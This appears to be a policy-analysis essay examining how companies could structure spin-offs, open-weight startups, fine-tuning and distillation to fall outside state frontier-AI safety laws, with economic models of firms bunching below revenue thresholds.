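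Under substantive consolidation, a bankruptcy court can sometimes merge the assets and debts of several companies and pay all their creditors from one pool. The federal appeals court in New York allows this if creditors dealt with the companies as a single economic unit and did not rely on their separate identities, or if the companies' affairs are so entangled that consolidation benefits all creditors. The appeals court for Delaware, Pennsylvania and New Jersey set a stricter standard in *In re Owens Corning* (2005) and called the remedy a last resort. The doctrine does not directly help enforce a safety law, because it requires a bankruptcy and exists to treat creditors fairly. A well-run group with separate accounts would also not meet its conditions.

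The banking tests are the most useful on the list, and the only ones that would clearly reach both the spin-off and the joint venture. Congress wrote the definition of control and the Federal Reserve worked out the presumptions, so the tests are not something judges invented to deal with evasion. The Federal Reserve also has supervisors who can demand the contracts. The three state acts have an affiliate rule but no such definition, presumptions or supervisors. Their rule may even make the court doctrines harder to use, because a company can argue that the legislature chose to count only companies under common control and that judges should not add others. Ball's own draft statute defines control instead of leaving it to the courts, which is the better solution.

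The second part of the reply, that few companies are involved, is stronger. If a company with $20 billion in revenue spun off its AI division shortly before a large training run, the press and the regulator would notice. The state could then concentrate its lawyers on a single case, and the legislature could amend the law. This is an advantage over employment or tax law, where thousands of small firms can stay under a threshold without attracting attention.

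Noticing a structure does not by itself provide a legal ground to challenge it, however. The test under the acts is who controls whom, and none of them makes the motive decisive, as an anti-circumvention clause would. Bad faith would also be hard to show, because P would have ordinary business reasons for whichever structure it chose. Companies spin off divisions to raise capital, share the cost of large projects with partners, and buy minority stakes in their suppliers, and large technology companies did all of this in AI before any state had a frontier law.

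The small number of companies also has a drawback, because each can afford excellent lawyers and can plan a structure long before a training run. An attorney general who wanted to challenge the spin-off would need the licence, the loan agreements and the records of who made the technical decisions, and would then have to win a dispute over the meaning of an undefined word. If the challenge succeeded, the penalty for a first violation would be at most $1 million.

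## Open-weight releases and models trained by small companies

Subsidiaries, spin-offs and joint ventures all leave some ownership tie that a regulator could treat as control. A large company has no such tie if it uses a model that an unrelated small company trained. It can buy a licence or, if the model is open-weight (anyone can download its trained parameters), run a copy on its own computers.

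This adds a fourth structure to the invented group:

- (d) S, a startup that had $60 million in revenue last year, trains a model with P's money and publishes the weights. P owns no shares in S, appoints none of its directors and has no veto over its decisions.

P's revenue doesn't count toward S's total, because being a customer gives P no power over S's management. A contract that gives P vetoes or step-in rights could change that, as it could for the spin-off.

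### What the startup owes

P's payments count as revenue for S, like the licence fees in the spin-off. If S's other sales stay at $60 million, P can pay up to $440 million in a year without making S a large frontier developer the following January.

That is more than enough for the training run. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations per second needs about 83 million hours to complete 3 x 10^26 operations. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $167 million, and a run just over 10^26 operations costs about $56 million. Salaries, data and failed experiments add to the cost, but one customer could pay for all of it without moving S out of the lower tier.

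If S uses 3 x 10^26 operations, it is a frontier developer in all three states but has only the lower tier's duties. Publishing the weights counts as deployment, so S must publish the basic transparency report by the day of release.

The duty to report incidents loses much of its value once the weights are public. California's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident, but S can't see how people use copies on their own machines. S may well learn of an attack from the news, and it can't switch the copies off.

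P can also get the model before the public does. Under all three acts, giving a third party access to a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment, and the Illinois act adds research to those purposes. P's engineers could therefore test the model for months before S owes a report, although P could hardly describe everyday commercial use as evaluation.

Suppose S stops training at 9 x 10^25 operations. It isn't a frontier developer and has no obligations under any of the acts. California and Illinois encourage developers to report critical safety incidents that involve smaller models. The amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), doesn't include this encouragement. California's special protection for safety staff also wouldn't apply, so they would have only the state's general whistleblower law.

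### Whether a paying customer "initiated the training"

The acts cover anyone who trains a frontier model or initiates its training. In the ordinary sense of the word, a company that orders a model, pays for it and chooses the starting date has initiated its training.

The rest of the definition makes that argument difficult in California and New York. It requires the same person to have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold, and S is the one using the computers. The more obvious purpose of the word "initiated" is to cover a developer whose training run is still under way.

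European law has clearer wording for this situation. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider is an entity that "develops or has a general-purpose AI model developed" and puts it on the market under its own name. The three states could have used similar wording to cover companies that commission a model, but they did not. Even under the European wording, P would not be the provider if S released the model under S's name. S would then have the full European duties, whatever its revenue.

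In the American states, the answer probably depends on how much of the work P does. If P only pays in advance for access to the finished model, it is a customer. If P rents the chips in its own name, supplies the data and approves the training plan, P is using the computing power and S looks like P's contractor.

Regulators in New York and Illinois have a second argument, because those states define a person to include a group acting in concert. Companies that contract to work jointly on a training run could be such a group. An ordinary purchase should not count, since otherwise every customer would form a group with its supplier. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), which proposes how to measure the cost and computing power behind AI models, similarly allows one developer to include several legal entities "in formal partnership".

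P can avoid the whole argument by paying nothing and waiting for somebody to publish a suitable model.

### Who is responsible for a modified model

P will probably want to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialized set of data. Suppose P adds 10^24 operations to S's 3 x 10^26, an increase of a third of one percent. The result is still a frontier model, but it is less clear whether P is now a frontier developer.

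SB 53 counts the computing for the original run and for any later changes "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". One can read this in two ways:

- On the own-compute reading, P counts only the operations that P itself performed, so it stays far below the threshold.
- On the inherited-compute reading, P takes over the total for the whole model, including S's run, and its $20 billion in revenue makes it a large frontier developer.

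Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, defended the own-compute reading in *More on SB 53*, written shortly before the legislature's final vote. He relied on the words "has used, or intends to use", which refer only to the person who trains the model. He concluded that a company with more than $500 million in revenue can avoid the upper tier by licensing another developer's base model and customizing it.

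Chilson expected most large companies outside the AI industry to do this anyway, because building a frontier model is expensive and difficult. If he is right, a regulator will rarely be able to tell avoidance from ordinary purchasing. He also predicted that California would respond with a law covering the customers.

A reader argued in a comment below his article that the compute used to train the original model counts toward the fine-tuner's total. The act requires the total to include the original training run, and that clause doesn't require the fine-tuner to have carried it out. The definition of a frontier developer uses the same total. Law firms and policy groups have not settled the point. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the count as cumulative but doesn't address a change of developer, and Cooley advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check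 whether New York's act covers them.

The own-compute reading is stronger in California and New York. It gives effect to the words about what the person has used. The cumulative clause still matters under this reading because it prevents a developer from leaving its own fine-tuning out of the total. The inherited-compute reading would also treat a student who retrains a downloaded model on a desktop computer as a frontier developer, which fits badly with a law meant to spare small companies.

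The outcome is less clear under the Illinois act, which leaves out the phrase about what the person has used and covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". Those specifications count the computing power used in the original training run.

The choice of reading matters most when neither company passes the threshold alone. Suppose S publishes a model trained with 8 x 10^25 operations and P adds 3 x 10^25. The total is 1.1 x 10^26, so the finished product is a frontier model, but on the own-compute reading it has no frontier developer. S and P could produce this result without ever communicating, unlike the four subsidiaries that divided a training run under their parent's plan.

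California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 x 10^25 operations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* also describes a spending rule, which would have made the fine-tuner responsible if it spent $10 million or more and the original developer responsible if it spent less. SB 53 has no equivalent rules for fine-tuned models.

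Original developers had the opposite worry, that they would be responsible for changes outsiders made to their models. SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, and Chilson feared that S might owe one whenever an outsider changed its model's weights. Three trade associations asked for a clause ruling this out, in a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted in its September analysis, but the legislature didn't add one. The fear seems overstated, because the duty falls on a developer that deploys the modified version, and S doesn't deploy P's version. But if P isn't a frontier developer, nobody has to report on that version.

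### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a large number of questions to one model (the teacher) and trains another (the student) to give similar answers. The student can gain some of the teacher's abilities with a small fraction of the compute used to train the teacher.

In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to help produce about 800,000 training examples, fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on them, and published the resulting models. Developers can also use this technique, called distillation, without the permission of the original model's owner. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

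The three acts almost certainly do not count a teacher model's training toward the total for a student distilled from it. Even on the inherited-compute reading, an earlier training run counts only if the developer modifies the model it produced, and distillation leaves the teacher unchanged. If S publishes a model trained with 3 x 10^26 operations, P can distill it into a new model using 10^25 operations and remain outside the acts.

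New York's first RAISE Act defined a frontier model either by its training compute and cost or as a model that a developer distilled from a frontier model (Hunton, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, 2025). A distilled model had to have a compute cost of more than $5 million, a figure that also appears in a summary by the law firm Willkie (2025). At $2 per chip-hour, $5 million buys about 9 x 10^24 operations, so the distillation provision would have covered models at less than a tenth of the main compute threshold. The March 2026 amendments removed this provision.

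Removing the provision mattered less for small companies than for large ones. The first act, with its $100 million spending test, would not have covered a startup that distilled one model for $10 million, but it could have covered a large company that produced several expensive distilled models.

### The European rules on modified and open models

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a company that modifies another's model as a provider in its own right if the modification takes more than one-third of the computing power used for the original. The company's duties then cover only the modification. The guidelines don't bind the courts.

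S's model took 3 x 10^26 operations to train, and one-third of that is 10^26, so P's small fine-tune would not make P a provider. S would remain responsible for the original. The original developer also can't use the one-third rule to present its own later work as a new model. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), further training by the original provider, or on its behalf, is part of the same model however much computing it takes.

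The rule is stricter for the modifier when the original developer does not disclose its training compute. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), if that figure is unavailable and the model poses systemic risk, the modifier must compare its own compute with one-third of 10^25 operations. P's limit would then fall from 10^26 operations to about 3.3 x 10^24. A large customer therefore has a reason to insist that S disclose its training compute.

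The table applies the American readings and the European rule to three versions of structure (d), assuming that P knows S's figure and puts its modified model on the European market.

| S's training run | P's modification | P in California, own-compute reading | P in California, inherited-compute reading | European rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 x 10^26 | 10^24 | Not covered | Large frontier developer | S is the provider, P is not |
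| 8 x 10^25 | 3 x 10^25 | Not covered | Large frontier developer | S and P are both providers |
| 3 x 10^26 | 1.2 x 10^26 | Large frontier developer | Large frontier developer | S and P are both providers |

The European Commission exempts providers of free and open-source models, whose weights are public, from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, giving documentation to companies that build on the model, and appointing a representative in the EU. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. These exemptions don't apply to the most powerful models, which fall in the systemic-risk tier.

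The model must also be free of charge. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that a developer loses the exemption if it charges for commercial use while letting others use the model for free. If S sold P commercial rights on those terms, S would lose the exemption even for a model trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP. The American acts have no exemption for open models, so S gains nothing under them by publishing the weights.

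### How close small open-weight developers are to the frontier

Structure (d) is useful to P only if a company of S's size can train a model worth having. The best evidence comes from China, where several young companies publish the weights of their strongest models.

Two of these companies listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and therefore disclose their revenue. For 2025, Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, reported 724 million yuan, or about $100 million, and MiniMax reported $79 million. Both figures are far below the $500 million threshold but rising fast. If Z.ai's revenue kept growing at its 2025 rate of about 130 percent a year, it would pass the threshold during 2027.

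DeepSeek and Moonshot are private and publish no accounts, so any revenue figure for them is an estimate. DeepSeek's founder also controls the hedge fund High-Flyer, whose revenue would count toward DeepSeek's total under the affiliate rule. Some open-weight developers are large. Alibaba and Meta, which have both published leading open models, each have annual revenue of more than $100 billion.

These developers rarely disclose training compute, but some publish figures from which it can be estimated. A common rule of thumb multiplies six by the number of active parameters (those the model uses for each piece of text) and by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. The parameter and token counts in the table come from the developers, and the last two columns are estimates.

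| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai GLM-5 (February 2026) | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 x 10^24 | 7 percent |
| Moonshot Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 32 billion | About 30.5 trillion | 5.9 x 10^24 | 6 percent |
| DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 x 10^24 | 3 percent |
| Arcee Trinity Large (January 2026) | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 x 10^24 | 1 percent |

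The estimates leave out reinforcement learning and other training after the main run, so the true totals are higher. But to reach 10^26, GLM-5 would have needed additional training that used more than thirteen times the compute of its main run. All four models are also below the European figure of 10^25 by these estimates. Newer models may well have used more compute.

These companies are much closer to the leaders in capability than in training compute. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. In January 2026, it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Epoch AI estimated the training compute of Grok 4, a leading American model of 2025, at 5 x 10^26 operations, more than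 seventy times the estimate for GLM-5.

A model can be nearly as capable as its rivals and still be less safe. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, pointed out that DeepSeek's latest models fell below SB 53's compute threshold even though U.S. government tests had found them much easier to manipulate than their rivals. In those tests, by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

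In March 2026, TechCrunch reported that Cursor, a fast-growing American company that makes a programming tool, had based its Composer 2 model on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. A Cursor employee said that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computing and Cursor's own training for the rest. That would put the total near 2.4 x 10^25 operations, below the American threshold on either reading. Under the European one-third rule, Cursor's share would be large enough to make it a provider. Nothing suggests that Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 to avoid a safety law, and the model's low cost and capability are enough to explain the choice.

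It is uncertain whether the states could enforce even the basic duties against a Chinese developer. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets the acts as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states. But Cooley notes that SB 53 doesn't specify its territorial reach, and that California courts generally presume that state law doesn't apply outside the state. A regulator could easily reach an American company that downloads the model, but the company has no duties under the reading that counts only its own compute.

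The American startup Reflection AI could soon fit structure (d) more closely. It raised $2 billion in October 2025 to train frontier models and publish their weights. At $2 per chip-hour, $200 million of that would buy 3.6 x 10^26 operations. Crowell reports that only a handful of models now exceed 10^26 operations, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. As the number grows, more of these models will probably come from companies with little revenue.

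### The dispute over exempting small developers

Supporters of the revenue exemption want new companies to be able to challenge the leaders. Chilson, who opposed SB 53, accepted that the exemption had a practical justification, because sparing small companies the cost of compliance could keep the law from protecting incumbents and encourage new entrants to attempt very large training runs. Anthropic told the legislature that smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models, but the exemption matters only for smaller companies that have already begun to train one.

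Open-weight developers can also argue that their models aid research. Outside experts can examine a downloaded model in ways that a closed one doesn't allow, and universities can experiment on it without training their own. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recognized this benefit, as well as the danger that people can easily alter such models for harmful purposes.

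The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, in the letter that the committee quoted, argued that SB 53 "should focus on model risk, not developer size" and gave DeepSeek as their example. The associations had an interest in making this argument, because they represent large companies that would have to comply while smaller rivals did not. But they could quote Governor Newsom's own expert group, which had cautioned against thresholds based on general properties of the developer. The group warned that such thresholds could miss small companies with influential and risky models while covering huge companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI.

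Chilson made the same objection more bluntly, saying that a model trained with 10^26 operations "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it". He also thought the risks were small and the law not worth its cost for companies of any size, so he took the inconsistency as a reason to doubt the whole act. Someone who takes the risks seriously could use the same premise to argue that the law should cover startups too.

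Chilson's economic objection applies most directly to structure (d). He wrote that size-based thresholds can favor large buyers that outsource a regulated activity to smaller, exempt companies. An exemption meant to help S compete with P would then also help P, because P could buy the model without the duties it would have if it trained the model itself.

Open weights strengthen the case for including small developers in one respect. If S discovers a dangerous fault after release, it can't recall the copies that others have downloaded, while a company that offers its model only through its own website can still correct the fault. An assessment of catastrophic risk is therefore most useful before an open release, but the acts exempt S from the duty to make one.

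The open-weight models in the table, though, would remain outside the acts even if the revenue threshold were abolished, because on these estimates neither GLM-5 nor Kimi K2.5 comes close to 10^26 operations.

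## When avoiding a threshold pays in theory

Some of these structures might survive a court challenge, but a company would use one only if it cost less than complying with the duties it avoided. Chilson warned in *More on SB 53* that size thresholds distort how firms grow. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports a worry that companies will arrange their operations to stay below $500 million in revenue. A simple economic model shows which companies would have reason to do so.

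### Notches and kinks

Economists distinguish two kinds of threshold, kinks and notches. *Bunching* (Kleven 2016) describes a kink as a break in the slope of what people or firms can choose, and a notch as a break in the level. At a kink, only the cost of further growth rises. Income tax brackets usually work this way, because the higher rate applies only to income above the line. At a notch, crossing the line brings a cost all at once.

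The revenue threshold in the three state laws is a notch. A frontier developer with exactly $500 million in revenue has only the basic duties, but with one more dollar it has all the duties of the upper tier. A legislature could have created a kink instead, for example by charging frontier developers 1 percent of their revenue above $500 million. A developer with $1 billion in revenue would pay $5 million, and one with $510 million would pay $100,000. A developer that makes 20 cents of profit on each additional dollar of sales would still keep 19 cents, so it would have almost as much reason to grow as it would without the charge.

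### Holding back revenue

Suppose a frontier developer would have yearly revenue of R without the law, and R is above $500 million. Let m be its profit margin on additional sales and F the yearly cost of the duties that apply only above the line. Growing to R earns the company an additional m × (R − $500 million) but costs it F. It does better by staying at the line if

R − $500 million < F/m.

With F at $5 million and m at 20 percent, F/m is $25 million, so only companies that would otherwise have between $500 million and $525 million in revenue gain by staying below the threshold. A company that would reach $510 million makes $2 million in profit on the last $10 million of sales but pays $5 million for the duties, so it is $3 million better off without those sales. At $540 million, the additional profit is $8 million, so growing is the better choice.

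Both numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. The table shows the revenue below which holding back pays.

| Yearly cost of the duties (F) | Margin of 5 percent | Margin of 20 percent | Margin of 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $520 million | $505 million | $502 million |
| $5 million | $600 million | $525 million | $510 million |
| $20 million | $900 million | $600 million | $540 million |

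Published estimates suggest that paperwork and an audit alone would cost less than $5 million. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives rough estimates of $300,000 to $600,000 for a limited audit, $1 million or more for a deeper one, and several million dollars a year for one with continuous access. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) used several language models to estimate how long a developer would need to comply with an earlier version of the RAISE Act. The results ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, or at most about $560,000 at an assumed $200 an hour. These estimates are rough. According to *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?*, three industry groups said a federal estimate for a proposed AI reporting rule, equal to about 333 hours per company, was much too low.

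The relevant margin is the profit on additional sales, not the company's overall profit. A developer that loses money because it spends heavily on research may still keep half of each additional subscription dollar, since it has already paid for the model. That would put it in the right-hand column, where the range is narrowest.

The formula also assumes that every additional sale is equally profitable. If the margin instead falls steadily from 20 percent at the line to zero at the size the company would choose without the law, the average margin on those sales is 10 percent and the range doubles, to $550 million. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, derive the same pattern for income tax. Suppose crossing a line costs a taxpayer a fixed sum, and the taxpayer keeps a share 1 − t of each additional rupee. To earn back that sum, the taxpayer must exceed the line by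 the sum divided by 1 − t. Nobody should choose an income between the line and that point, because stopping at the line would leave them with more money for less work. People who would have earned somewhat more than that also cut back, because the additional income isn't worth the effort.

Limiting sales to stay under a threshold is less attractive for a fast-growing AI company than the formula implies. If a developer with $400 million in revenue would double its sales next year, stopping at $500 million means giving up $300 million in sales, or $60 million in profit at a 20 percent margin, to save $5 million. Investors would object even to a small loss of sales. If they value a startup at 20 times its revenue, giving up $25 million in sales lowers its value by $500 million.

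Such a company could delay sales instead of giving them up. Suppose it expects $510 million in revenue in 2028 and $800 million in 2029. If it delivers $10 million of services in January instead of December, its 2028 revenue is $500 million and it enters the upper tier a year later. That saves $5 million, and the main downside is waiting a few weeks for payment. The company can do this only once or twice, though, because the postponed sales add to the next year's total.

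### Splitting the business

A company far above the line can't sensibly hold back. P, the invented parent with $20 billion in revenue, would have to give up $19.5 billion in sales, which would cost it $3.9 billion in profit at a 20 percent margin. It can avoid the duties only by changing who trains the model. Moving the training to a separate company pays if

F > I + S + p × C,

where I is the yearly cost of losing integration (the two companies can no longer work as one), S is the legal expense per year, p is the yearly chance that a regulator or court reclassifies the new company as large, and C is the cost to P and the new company if that happens.

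Suppose F is again $5 million. The separation costs $10 million in legal and banking fees, which P spreads over five years, so S is $2 million. Reclassification has a 20 percent chance of happening and would cost $10 million ($5 million for the duties, $1 million in penalties and $4 million in lawyers' fees), so its expected cost is $2 million a year. The separation therefore saves money only if lost integration costs less than $1 million a year. If the AI division spends $300 million a year, a cost increase of a third of one percent would cancel the savings.

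Avoiding the duties saves a group with $20 billion in revenue about as much as one with $600 million, but the cost of lost integration grows with the amount of work the companies do together. Large groups therefore have little reason to separate just to avoid the duties. If P already wants to separate for another reason, such as raising money from outside investors, it would incur most of these costs anyway, and even a small saving could decide a close case.

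The saving may also be temporary. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (2019) summarizes the legal scholar Victor Fleischer's list of limits on regulatory arbitrage, which includes political, legal, professional and ethical constraints as well as transaction costs. Chilson advised companies that rely on the revenue exemption to plan for it to shrink or disappear. If the legislature closed the gap after two years, P's $10 million in fees would average $5 million a year and cancel out the saving.

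### How counting affiliates raises the price

If the three acts counted each company's revenue separately, P could train the model in a wholly owned subsidiary, keep all the profit and still choose the subsidiary's directors. The two companies would remain almost as integrated as before, so avoiding the duties would cost little more than the legal work.

Because the acts count affiliates' revenue (an aggregation rule), P has to give up control of the new company to escape the duties. The new company can then sell the model to P's competitors, raise the licence fee once P depends on it, or decide to train something P doesn't need. For a company that expects AI to be central to its business, any of these could cost far more than $5 million a year.

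Vetoes and exclusive rights would protect P, but they make a finding of control more likely, as in the spin-off, so reducing I raises p. In the example, a 50 percent chance of reclassification has an expected cost of $5 million, which cancels the saving even if P loses no integration.

*The Law of Two Prices* (Partnoy, 2019) describes regulatory arbitrage as targeting the gap between the economic substance of a transaction and its legal treatment. An aggregation rule narrows that gap, because P can't change its legal position without also changing who runs the AI business. How much it narrows the gap depends on the control test.

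### Costs outside the compliance budget

The duties can also cost a developer money in ways that don't appear as audit fees or staff time:

- Public disclosure can help competitors. A safety framework and summaries of risk assessments may show them how a developer tests its models, although the acts allow it to redact trade secrets.
- An audit gives outsiders access to sensitive material. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that deep access can expose a company to leaks, theft and legal risks, and recommends secure testing environments, which also cost money.
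- A large developer may have to delay a release until its risk summaries are ready. If it earns $600 million a year, all from its newest model, a week's delay postpones about $11.5 million in sales and $2.3 million in profit. It loses that profit only if customers go elsewhere.
- Internal records can become evidence in lawsuits. California requires large developers to brief their officers and directors every quarter on concerns that staff report anonymously. Chilson expected plaintiffs' lawyers to use those briefings to show that a board knew of a problem.

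These costs could plausibly bring F to $20 million, which would raise the upper end of the holding-back range from $525 million to $600 million at a 20 percent margin.

But F should include only what the law adds to a developer's existing practice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), by Governor Newsom's expert group, notes that companies already produce much of this information for internal use. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a developer can also include its transparency report in a larger document that it would publish anyway, such as a model's system card. Brookings suggests that startups may adopt such practices voluntarily because customers and investors will come to expect them. For a developer that already has a safety framework and outside evaluators, F may be well below $5 million.

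### Ignoring the duties instead

A company above the line can also choose not to comply. It will choose the cheaper of F and the expected cost of a breach, so both conditions should use the smaller amount. If a developer expects a 50 percent chance of a $1 million penalty, the breach costs it $500,000 on average. At a 20 percent margin, holding back would then pay only up to $502.5 million in revenue, and in the splitting example, legal fees alone would exceed the savings.

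Low, capped penalties therefore weaken the incentive to restructure. But they may encourage a company that has already separated its AI business to treat itself as below the threshold and file nothing, because it loses less if a court reclassifies it. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI law in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered, which led to widespread "null compliance".

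In the European Union, by contrast, compliance costs and penalties together favor legal avoidance over open breach. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) argues that high compliance costs give companies a reason to get around the AI Act, while fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide revenue give them a reason to obey its letter. The maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is lower, at 3 percent of revenue, but that would still be $600 million for P.

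The American penalties could add up if a state counted each missing document separately. In New York, five violations could cost as much as $13 million if the last four counted as later violations. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* bases the penalty on the severity of the violation, so a first lapse may cost much less than the maximum. A developer would also have to consider its reputation with customers and staff. Superficial compliance is more likely than open refusal, because anyone can see that a company's website has no safety framework, but few people can tell that a risk summary leaves out an important test.

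### Labs with little revenue

A lab that has raised $5 billion and sells almost nothing is already in the lower tier, so the revenue threshold gives it no reason to limit its sales or split into separate companies. Its revenue is low because of its business plan, and would be the same if the threshold were $300 million.

The threshold could still influence how such a lab takes in money, because selling a licence produces revenue and selling shares does not. But selling shares dilutes existing owners, few of whom would accept much dilution to save $5 million a year.

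The compute threshold is also a notch, but a small one for such a lab, because crossing it brings only the basic duties. For P, crossing it brings the full upper tier of duties at once. P could stop training just short of 10^26 if the last few percent of computing power would improve the model only a little.

### Predictions that data can test

There are too few frontier developers to show a statistical pattern near $500 million, but data on firms near other thresholds can test the model. It predicts the following:

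- A notch produces bunching, an excess of firms just below the line with a shortage just above it. A kink produces a smaller excess and no shortage. The range above a notch won't be empty, because some firms can't adjust or don't notice the line. At least half of the taxpayers in the range that Kleven and Waseem studied stayed there.
- The shortage extends further above the line where the duties cost more or margins are lower. For AI developers, the incentive should increase in 2028, when Davis Wright Tremaine expects Illinois's framework and audit duties to begin.
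- Firms near the line move sales from December to January if the law measures revenue by calendar year. If the missing December sales never reappear, the firms are holding back real growth.
- Firms far above the line don't shrink. Any response from them takes the form of separate companies or purchases from smaller suppliers.
- Where a law counts each company alone, groups create subsidiaries but keep the same owners. Where it counts affiliates, fewer groups split, and those that do keep stakes just below the level that counts as control.
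- Where penalties are low compared with the cost of compliance, more firms fail to file than restructure. Where penalties rise with revenue, restructuring is more common.

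## Statistical studies of firms that stay below a threshold

Thousands of firms operate near the size thresholds in labor, tax, banking and securities law, enough for economists to test whether firms bunch just below them. Most studies find that firms do, but the findings differ on how. Some firms hold back hiring or sales, while others only report smaller numbers without changing their operations. Both responses can look the same in the statistics, but a legislature would need a different remedy for each.

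### How a bunching study works

One way to measure a rule's effect is to compare firms just below the threshold with firms just above it, but this works only if firms can't choose their side. A firm that stopped hiring at 49 employees to avoid a rule at 50 probably differs from firms of similar size in other ways too. According to *Identifying Causal Effects under Kink Setting* (2024), the assumptions behind this comparison fail when firms fully control the measure a threshold uses, and researchers then turn to bunching methods. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2021), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes how researchers use the manipulation itself as evidence of a rule's cost, since a costlier rule should push more firms below the threshold.

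Suppose a country applies a rule to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A researcher would proceed as follows:

1. Count the companies in bands $10 million wide. The band from $490 million to $500 million holds 160.
2. Fit a smooth curve through the bands well away from the line, and extend it across the gap. This estimates the distribution without the rule (the counterfactual), and it predicts 100 companies in that band.
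3. Subtract. The band has 60 companies too many, and the bands above the line should lack about 60.
4. Convert the excess into money. At 100 companies per $10 million, 60 companies fill a range $6 million wide, so the largest company that chose to stop at the line would otherwise have reached $506 million. At a 20 percent profit margin it gave up $1.2 million a year, which is the estimated yearly cost of the rule.

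The last step assumes that every company in the $6 million range moved below the threshold. If half of them didn't notice it or couldn't adjust, the range must have been $12 million wide, and the estimated cost doubles to $2.4 million. The correction can be large, because many of the taxpayers in Kleven and Waseem's data didn't move.

The result also depends on the curve, which nobody can observe. Researchers estimate it from nearby bands, a known statistical regularity, or the years before the rule began. Each choice has a weakness, because firms tend to report round numbers, several rules may begin at the same size, and the economy changes from year to year. The method also needs the exact sizes of many firms, and Kleven links the method's spread to researchers' growing access to government records.

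### France's 50-employee line

At 50 employees, a French firm had to set up a works council (an elected staff body with a budget from the employer), a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) estimated the cost of these duties using the tax records of all French firms, about 2.2 million firms a year, from 1995 to 2007. They based their main estimates on manufacturers in 2000.

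Their counterfactual is a power law, in which the number of firms of size n falls in proportion to n^(−β). They estimated β at about 1.8, so firms of any given size are about 3.5 times as common as firms twice that size. On logarithmic scales, a power law is a straight line. The French data follow such a line up to about 45 employees, then show an excess of firms up to 49 and a shortage from there to about 59. Beyond that, they follow a lower, parallel line.

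The bulge and the lower line correspond to different kinds of cost. A fixed yearly cost gives firms near 50 a reason to stay small but doesn't make a firm with 500 employees shrink. A cost per worker makes every firm above the threshold smaller, which lowers the whole line. In the model,

T = τ^(−(β − 1)/(1 − θ)),

where T is the height of the lower line relative to the first one, τ is the factor by which the rules multiply the cost of a worker, and θ is the percentage by which output grows when a firm adds 1 percent more workers. With β at 1.8 and θ at 0.8, the exponent is −4. A line about 9 percent lower then implies that the rules raise the cost of labor by 2.3 percent, which is the study's main result.

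The estimate is sensitive to θ, which the study takes from earlier research. It falls to 0.7 percent if θ is 0.9 and rises to 5.9 percent if θ is 0.5. The model also produces a negative fixed cost. In the model, a firm that crosses the threshold gains the equivalent of 94 percent of one worker's wage each year. Garicano and colleagues suggest that the compulsory record-keeping helps firms run better. The negative cost may equally mean that the model doesn't describe firms near the threshold very well.

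"Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution" estimates that French labor laws that apply from 50 employees cost the economy 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. With flexible wages, nearly all of the loss is money that firms above the threshold spend on complying, and the distortion of firm sizes accounts for only 0.02 percent of GDP. A large cluster of firms just below a threshold can therefore do little damage to the economy.

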